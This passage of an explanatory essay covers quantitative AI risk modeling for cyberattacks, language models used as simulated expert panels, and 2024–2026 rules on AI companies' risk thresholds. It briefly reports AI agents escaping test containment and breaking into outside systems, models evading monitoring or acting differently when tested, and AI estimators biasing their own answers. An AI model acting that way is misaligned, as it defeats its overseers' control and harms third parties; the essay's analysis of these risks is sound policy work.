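Koessler and colleagues also give the arguments against. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. The same model can help a hacker break into a hospital or help the hospital find its weak points first, so its risks are hard to separate from its benefits. Someone also has to decide how much benefit justifies a given harm, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators can most legitimately make those choices.

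Under their compromise, a company first sets a risk threshold. It then uses a risk model, a chain of estimates leading from an AI system's abilities to harm, to find the ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. This ability becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when it makes decisions about real AI systems.

Suppose 10 criminal groups each attempt 5 attacks of a certain kind a year. One attempt in 10 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2 million:

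10 × 5 × 0.10 × $2 million = $10 million a year

Experts think that an AI model able to solve hacking puzzles of a certain difficulty would let each group make 6 attempts and succeed in 15% of them:

10 × 6 × 0.15 × $2 million = $18 million a year

The model adds $8 million. If the company had decided to accept at most $5 million, it would set its capability threshold somewhat below puzzles of that difficulty. After that, its testers would only have to find out which puzzles a new model can solve.

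American nuclear regulators did something similar with their limit on core damage, and could later show that a plant meeting it would also meet their cancer objective. An AI company would find this harder to show, because the link between its two thresholds depends on people it doesn't control. If the number of criminal groups in the example doubled, the same model, with the same puzzle score, would add $16 million instead of $8 million. The capability threshold would then be out of date, and the people testing the model wouldn't notice.

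The compromise avoids the main mistake of the 1970s, since no decision would rest on an estimate of total risk alone. But the errors in that estimate carry over into the capability threshold, where they are harder to see. A company that sets a threshold long before a particular model exists also has less reason to shade its numbers than JPMorgan had when its trading office was already over its limit. This advantage lasts only if the company can't easily redo the calculation later, and Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice within five months. So far, companies have mostly taken the third step without the first two.

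### From hacking puzzles to dollars

The second step needs a risk model, and the most detailed ones so far concern cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

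The researchers choose a scenario, made up of an attacker, a target and a kind of attack. Their nine scenarios range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices to government spies who steal missile designs. They then divide each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of 14 hacking tactics. The calculation resembles one path through an event tree, because the attack succeeds only if every stage does.

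Next they estimate the losses without AI. One scenario concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copy its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. These are the baseline estimates for each stage, assuming the earlier ones worked:

| Stage | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting in through a flaw in public-facing software | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
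| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Finding the important systems | 85% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Keeping remote control | 90% |
| Sending the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting files and disabling recovery | 80% |
| All nine | 6.4% |

A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, mostly for getting the company running again. With 10 groups making 200 attempts each,

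10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The estimates of 10 groups and 200 attempts a year are rough. To get the first, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal outfits that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that 200 were groups of the right size, that 40% of those attacked companies like these, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. They thought the true number could be anywhere from 1 to 40. For the attempts, they estimated 150 a year from a group's workload, 350 from its recorded successes, and 400 from the idea that a gang needs about one paid ransom a month to keep up its morale.

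Murray and colleagues then invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how different levels of AI ability would change each number in the ransomware model, and nine accepted. The researchers defined each level by the hardest task an AI could solve on one of two benchmarks. Cybench contains hacking competition puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each number, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again.

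Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline they had been shown, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. Because the work was slow, Murray and colleagues used human experts for only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts.

Finally, a computer draws values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and multiplies them. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, which affects the average. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attempts and the success rate, while another expects no change. Losses then either quadruple or stay the same, for an average factor of 2.5. A simulation that mixed the two experts' answers would also produce cases where only one number doubles, and the average would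 fall to (4 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

For ransomware, the simulated experts' answers gave these yearly losses:

| AI available to the criminals | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves the hardest benchmark tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

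The high figure in the first row is about 200 times the low one, so if a regulator set a limit of $500 million, this estimate couldn't show whether losses were above or below it. The figures also can't be compared directly with the $102 million baseline, which came from simple multiplication. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Models have also improved a lot since October 2025, so the second row is probably the better guide now.

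Across the nine scenarios, the models of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven. In the other two, government espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, they appeared to lower them. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would get in the way of skilled hackers, but part of the decrease seems to come from the arithmetic. The method estimates the average of an uncertain quantity as

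average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the baseline for some quantity runs from 1 to 40 and is most likely 10, the average is 13.5. If an estimator then narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10 and expected losses drop by a quarter, even though the most likely value is still 10. Murray and colleagues noticed that their simulated experts often narrowed the range in this way.

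They also compared how much each number contributed to the increase, using logarithms because the numbers multiply. In the earlier example, attempts rose by a factor of 1.2 and the success rate by 1.5, so attempts account for ln 1.2 / ln 1.8, or 31%, of the rise and the success rate for 69%. No single number dominated across the nine scenarios.

The models leave out better defenses and the safeguards on commercial AI systems, which biases their estimates upward. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attacks, which biases the estimates downward. In the report that published the estimates, Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet, though they think the models can help set priorities. The NRC gave its staff much the same advice about the Reactor Safety Study in 1979.

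### Translating the companies' thresholds

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to express companies' existing thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons as expected yearly harm. For automated AI research, they used the pace of AI progress instead. They found that OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks and Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold describe roughly the same danger, so a common minimum seems possible there. OpenAI's "Critical" level had no equivalent at the other two companies they examined.

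Their method also takes into account who can use a model:

extra harm = exposure × extra harm if anyone can use the model through the company's servers

Exposure is 1 for ordinary public access and less than 1 if the company serves only vetted customers. It can be more than 1 if the company publishes the model's weights, because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Suppose the model that added $8 million a year went only to vetted customers, with an exposure of 0.25. It would add $2 million and stay under the $5 million limit. If the company published the weights and exposure rose to 1.5, the model would add $12 million. A capability threshold alone can't show this difference, because the model has the same abilities in both cases.

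Anterola and colleagues describe their parameter values as illustrative, and their evidence is weakest for the exposure figures. A company that wanted to release a model could therefore assume low exposure, and no one could prove it wrong.

### Language models as experts

For NUREG-1150, the NRC's study of five reactors, several hundred experts gave estimates over several years. AI models change too fast for such a slow process. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested whether language models could give the estimates instead. (Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's cyber models.) In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz gave five copies of a language model different roles, such as malware engineer or intelligence analyst, and had another copy write the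 summary.

Nobody knows the true answers to most questions in a risk model, so the researchers first tested the panel on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores and descriptions. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The correlation between estimated and true scores was at least 0.91, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the panels did far worse, as one would expect if they had been using relevant knowledge.

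Still, guessing a familiar AI system's test score is much easier than guessing how many more criminals would take up ransomware if they had that system. Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with human experts on the harder kind of question. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had asked two groups of people how likely hackers were to develop malware successfully with AI models of different abilities. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5.0. On SaferAI's ransomware questions, the simulated panels came close to the human experts on probabilities but less so on counts, such as the number of attackers. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of melting ice sheets. For 2050, under strong warming, the panels estimated about half as much sea-level rise from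 the ice as the scientists had.

Simulated panels are much easier to reassemble than human ones, which helped in one case. The briefing for the ransomware study put the share of victims who pay at 30% and their average payment at $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but most simulated panelists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasoning, clarified the question and ran the panel again. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median.

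But because a simulated panel is cheap to run, a company could also rerun it with slightly different wording until it liked the answer. The panel is also less varied than it looks. Different roles played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points per question before discussion and only 0.5 afterwards. The same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Five copies of one model are therefore more like one expert asked five times, and averaging their answers won't remove a mistake they share. The models were also overconfident. In the benchmark test, the ranges they gave as plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time.

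*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop of 22 experts and subsequent analysis, raises a further worry about using AI estimators to assess AI risk: they would have the same kind of architecture as the systems whose danger they estimate. A more capable model might infer how its answers will be used and bias them. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even if it is no more accurate.

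### Why cyberattacks came first

Because cybercrime happens every day, researchers have data on it from police complaints, surveys of victims by insurers and security companies, and analysts' estimates of total ransom payments. This let Murray and colleagues check their ransomware model against real-world data. In their baseline, each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person, the worldwide total would be about $600 million. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated the 2024 total at $813 million. This is weak support for the model, since errors in the number of groups and the number of attempts could cancel out, but a model of reactor meltdowns can't be tested even this well.

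The data are still poor. Victims often keep quiet, and hardly anyone records failed attacks. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If a new AI model added $1 billion a year to the worldwide total, the increase would be 0.2% of the central estimate, too small to detect in the statistics. Incident databases usually don't record whether AI played a part. As more criminals use AI, researchers will also lose the AI-free attacks they need as a baseline.

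Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons and found too little evidence to support a numerical estimate. Few groups have tried to make such weapons, and no researcher can ethically test whether an AI model helps people carry out a real attack. Researchers can give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks instead, but in Anthropic's experience with one such trial, the results were unclear and arrived late.

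Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own aims and people can't stop it, has no precedent. Researchers can test in experiments whether a model deceives people or evades monitoring, but they can't measure how often this would lead to a disaster. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Neither field has a shared list of attack stages like the one cybersecurity specialists have built from years of real break-ins.

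One response is to adapt nuclear-style PRA so that it depends less on past failures. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework called PRA for AI, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others. Ordinary PRA begins with a fairly complete list of what can fail. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI system, so assessors go through its characteristics instead: what it can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. For each one, they ask what harm could follow from the system being good or bad at something. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from a harm to whatever would make it possible.

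The result is a report card that lists bands of risk and the assumptions behind them. When the evidence is thin, giving a band is more honest than giving a precise figure. Bands also make it easier to examine a danger without statistics. But unless the framework gives each band a numerical range, readers can disagree about what it means as widely as Kent's colleagues did about "serious possibility."

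### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticize a more ambitious kind of estimate, the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers three ways to make such an estimate. The first is to count past cases, as a car insurer does with accidents, but there are no comparable past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the chance from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts using observations and the laws of physics, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgment. They argue that a good record on ordinary forecasting questions doesn't show that someone is good at judging extremely rare events.

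The Brier score shows why. If the true chance of some kind of event is 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster always says 1 in 100, the exaggeration worsens her expected score by only

(0.01 − 0.0001)² ≈ 0.0001

A forecaster could overstate every rare danger a hundredfold and still appear excellent. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that governments should be able to justify restrictions to the people they restrict, and that expressing a guess as a percentage doesn't make it a justification if others can reasonably reject it.

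Supporters of risk modeling can reply that this describes estimates of extinction much better than estimates of ransomware losses. The ransomware model's baseline rests partly on counted crimes, and anyone can inspect the model's stages. But Murray and colleagues concede that no objective data connect a benchmark score with an increase in real attacks. That connection is personal judgment, and a company needs it to determine how dangerous its AI model is.

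A second reply is that a company that releases a model accepts some chance of harm, whether or not it gives a number. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts find out where they disagree. Both points seem right and are good reasons to make and publish estimates. But they don't show that an estimate is reliable enough to decide whether a model is over a limit.

In May 2026, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who helped write the workshop paper, discussed alternatives to probability for expressing uncertainty. One well-established alternative, evidence theory, lets an analyst leave part of the question open. Suppose 20% of the support from the evidence goes to the claim that an attack would succeed, 50% goes to the claim that it would fail, and the remaining 30% supports neither. The analyst then reports that the chance of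 success is between 20% and 50%. If the analyst reported only the midpoint, 35%, readers couldn't distinguish it from a figure based on thousands of recorded attacks.

Reporting such a range is more honest, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of success is above 5%, the decision is easy because the whole range is above 5%. If it is worth taking only above 30%, the range doesn't settle the question. A cautious regulator would use the upper end, though this would mean taking more precautions the less anyone knew. A company in a hurry would prefer the lower end. As with risk thresholds, it would help to choose the rule before knowing which answer it will give.

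Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest relying on probabilities for only part of AI risk management. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed rules against the worst outcomes. For example, aviation bans designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, which protects passengers even if the manufacturer's probability estimate is wrong. AI developers would find it hard to offer a similar guarantee because they only partly understand the inner workings of the models they train, whereas engineers choose the parts of an airplane and know what each one is for. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research on AI systems whose safety people can prove.

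### Unsolved problems

The workshop paper lists many gaps in current risk models. One is that most risk models treat their estimates as independent, even though the risks are linked. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for these links takes a lot of work, because 5 estimates form 10 pairs and 10 form 45. Each pair would need its own estimate of how closely the two risks are linked, with little data to base it on.

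Another problem is that researchers can model only some of the ways AI might cause harm, so their total is likely to underestimate the risk. Such an estimate can still be good enough for finding the most important dangers. But checking whether total risk is below a limit requires an estimate that is unlikely to be too low, and nobody can get one by adding up an incomplete list of harms.

Most models also describe an attack against a fixed defense, but real defenders respond, sometimes within hours. Researchers could build these responses into the model, which would add more uncertain numbers, or use simpler models and update them often. Workshop participants doubted that their small field had the money and people to keep up with AI. Other open questions are who should build the models, who should check them, and how much of them should be public.

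The hardest problem is validating the models, because the disasters that matter most haven't happened. Researchers can vary a doubtful number to see how much the result changes. This shows where better evidence would help, but a model can be wrong even if its result barely changes. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Suppose one model estimates that a company's AI system would cause $20 million of harm a year and another estimates $200 million, but in both, monitoring users prevents more harm than filtering the system's answers. The company would have a good reason to start with monitoring, but if its limit were $100 million of harm a year, it still wouldn't know whether it could release the system.

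## 2024–2026: What governments require of AI companies' risk thresholds

Someone has to decide whether $100 million of harm a year would be too much, even if a company can't tell whether its model would cause $20 million or $200 million. Governments have mostly left that decision to the company. Since 2024, they have persuaded or required AI developers to set thresholds through an international pledge, a European code and two American state laws. None of the four fixes the level of acceptable risk or requires a company to state the likelihood of harm in numbers.

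### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had agreed to publish safety frameworks. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable."

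Under the Seoul text, each company decides which risks are intolerable. It should get input from "trusted actors," including its home government "as appropriate," so it can decide not to consult the government. It can base a threshold on a model's capabilities, "estimates of risk," safeguards, or how people will use the model. The text gives no figure for "intolerable," whereas British nuclear regulators had set one of 1 in 10,000 a year for "unacceptable."

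The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, but the pledge is voluntary and contains no penalty. It also requires companies to explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. This requirement may be more useful, because outsiders can compare the explanations.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those large enough to affect society as a whole. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that gives them one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission reports in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant companies have signed.

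The thresholds are in the Code's chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces. For the main dangers, a company that signs must define measurable risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities," including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It may also include risk estimates in the definition, but doesn't have to. It must then justify how using the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and it may proceed with a model only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

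The company must also leave a safety margin. Suppose it considers the risk unacceptable once a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Its testers think better prompts might add 10 percentage points to the score they measured, and tools released later might add another 10. To leave a margin for both, the company would have to act when the measured score reaches 40%. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't prescribe a figure, and Anthropic's policy no longer does either.

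The Code comes closest of the four to requiring a probability. Companies must "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, but they may do so in words. One of the Code's examples of an adequate estimate is "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high." The Code doesn't define "unlikely." On the American intelligence agencies' official scale, the word means 20–45%, which would be an alarming chance of a biological attack.

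CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the requirement to define the tiers beforehand an important protection because it keeps a company from loosening its standard just before a release. But a company launching its first covered model may confirm its framework as late as two weeks before the model goes on sale, when it probably already has test results. Companies may also update their frameworks later. They must record how and why, and send an unredacted copy within five business days to the European AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. The office would therefore see a change that loosened the standard, though perhaps too late to prevent the release.

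### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to identify "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk," but developers choose those thresholds themselves.

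The law does define "catastrophic" risk numerically, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

These figures define severity and do not limit probability. Suppose two developers each study an attack that would kill 60 people. The first puts the chance that its model makes such an attack possible at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the second at 1 in 20. The expected deaths are

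60 × 0.00001 = 0.0006 a year for the first developer

60 × 0.05 = 3 a year for the second

The second model is 5,000 times as dangerous, but the attack exceeds the 50-person threshold in both cases. The threshold only determines which incidents count, so it can't determine whether either developer should stop. The only word in the definition that might help is "material," and it has no number attached. In aviation, the one-in-a-billion limit provides that number.

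The New York legislature came closer to limiting the risk itself. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The "unreasonable risk" standard would have let a court overrule the company's opinion of how much risk was too much, though it also set no numerical limit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and made the act similar to California's, with an effective date of January 1, 2027.

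| Instrument | Must a threshold exist? | Who sets its level? | Must likelihood be a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Yes, as a voluntary promise | The company, with government input "as appropriate" | No |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Yes, for companies that sign | The company, which must justify it to the AI Office | No, but it must give an estimate, if only in words |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Yes, in a published framework | The company | No |
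| RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | Yes, in a published framework | The company | No |

Illinois has since passed a similar law, with rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). As a side effect, all these laws give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because they oblige a company to follow its own framework and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one.

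### Enforcement in 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

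Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, describes earlier supervision as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of how people use the models.

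The AI Office asked a second round of questions after two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office considered them insufficient (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews). The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment and what they had since changed in their risk assessments, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

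That last question could matter for thresholds. A company that rated an escape as "unlikely" and then had one should be able to say whether it has raised the rating. If the rating were a probability, the office could also check whether the company had raised it enough. For example, if a company put the chance of an escape at 1 in 1,000 per test campaign and one happened within 20 campaigns, either the estimate was too low or something with about a 2% chance had happened.

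But Constantin also reports that lawyers doubt whether the AI Act applies to models in development, because it exempts research and testing. The Code covers development as well as sale. If the lawyers are right, the office can't enforce the company's promise about development, which is where the most capable models spend their first months.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 15. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. A court could decide whether OpenAI's monitoring was adequate without deciding how likely a disaster was, so the case may do little to define acceptable risk. The case could still affect other states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International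 Peace report, predicts that how California applies SB 53 will influence AI regulation across the United States and abroad.

### What "acceptable" means to the companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has described how developers choose their thresholds. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) presents thresholds as a way to keep risks "within acceptable levels" and describes frameworks as especially valuable where the harm could be severe and a model adds marginal risk. The companion report, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), describes thresholds as marking when a model's capabilities "may require additional scrutiny and/or safeguards."

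A threshold that triggers more work by staff does not by itself keep risk within acceptable levels. A company can set such a threshold sensibly without knowing the risk, but keeping risk acceptable requires judging how much remains after the work is done. A company that adds the safeguards its framework lists has responded to the threshold, but its risk may still be higher than the public would accept.

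*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds this gap throughout the industry. It concludes that capability thresholds often leave out circumstances such as who wants to attack whom, which makes safeguards harder to justify because nobody has tied them to a particular way of causing harm. Capability thresholds also suit some dangers badly, such as discrimination, because a test of what a model can do does not measure how often it discriminates against people.

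The review found that companies also apply their thresholds differently. Meta treats them more as limits that stop a release, while Anthropic and OpenAI use them as a series of levels, each requiring stricter safeguards than the last. Many companies leave out the safety margin that the EU Code requires. Companies also measure marginal risk against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models, so two companies could report the same marginal risk and mean quite different things.

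Criteria for total risk are often missing. A company may find the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control each just acceptable, but have no rule for deciding whether all three together are acceptable, or whether a large improvement in one could make up for a slight excess in another. The EU Code requires a judgment on overall risk, but Ziosi and colleagues found little research on how to make one when some risks are measured in dollars, some in deaths and some in violated rights.

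They classify the inconsistent use of thresholds as an implementation failure, which companies and regulators could fix without new science. They consider linking the criteria to actual harms a deeper problem, because established risk management doesn't fit AI well.

### Who should choose the level

Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. One argument for doing the same with AI is that the people who might die have not agreed to let a company decide how much danger they face. The company gets the revenue from a release but bears only part of the harm. Koessler and colleagues similarly argued that regulators are the most legitimate party to weigh harms against benefits.

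Competition is another reason. A company that chooses a strict level on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic cited this kind of pressure as a reason for loosening its policy in 2026. A common level would remove the disadvantage, at least among companies under the same regulator.

Only a body that oversees all the companies can limit their combined risk. Suppose a government would tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an AI disaster that kills more than 50 people, and there are ten developers. It could allow each of them 1 in 10,000, much as British regulators divided Concorde's permitted risk among possible failures. If each developer instead adopted 1 in 1,000 for itself, and the risks were independent, the combined chance could reach

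1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.00996, or about 1 in 100

Every company would meet a limit that seemed reasonable, but the public would face ten times the risk the government meant to allow.

The main argument for letting companies set their own risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks well enough to show that a model is below 1 in 10,000. A legal limit might therefore only lead companies to report estimates just below it, such as 1 in 11,000. Banks that were short of capital understated their trading risk even though supervisors could check it daily. Companies also know their models best, and they can revise a threshold in weeks when a test stops working, while changing a law takes years.

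The EU's experience with a simpler threshold supports this caution. Under the AI Act, officials presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned in 2025 that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. If lawmakers struggle to keep a threshold for computing power up to date, they would find it even harder to maintain one for catastrophic risk. The same experts wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, which suggests they thought it was too small for its existing tasks.

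These objections are strong reasons not to let a calculated probability decide each release, but weaker reasons to let companies choose the acceptable level of risk, because better science won't settle whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of 50 deaths is worth a model's benefits. That is a political choice, and British nuclear regulators made it for reactors while estimates of meltdown risk were still very uncertain. A government could state a level for AI now and use it at first only to question companies about their reasoning. It could also require companies to say what they mean by "unlikely", which would take almost no effort and would let officials compare companies' estimates.

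A regulator that did this would need some estimates of its own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published one in January 2024, judging that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The British government's scale for such terms puts "almost certain" at 95% or more, so readers could tell how sure the agency was. But the agency didn't say how large the increase would be. To compare its forecast with a limit like California's 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, it would also have to estimate how often a single attack would do that much damage, and how much of the increase came from any one company's model.
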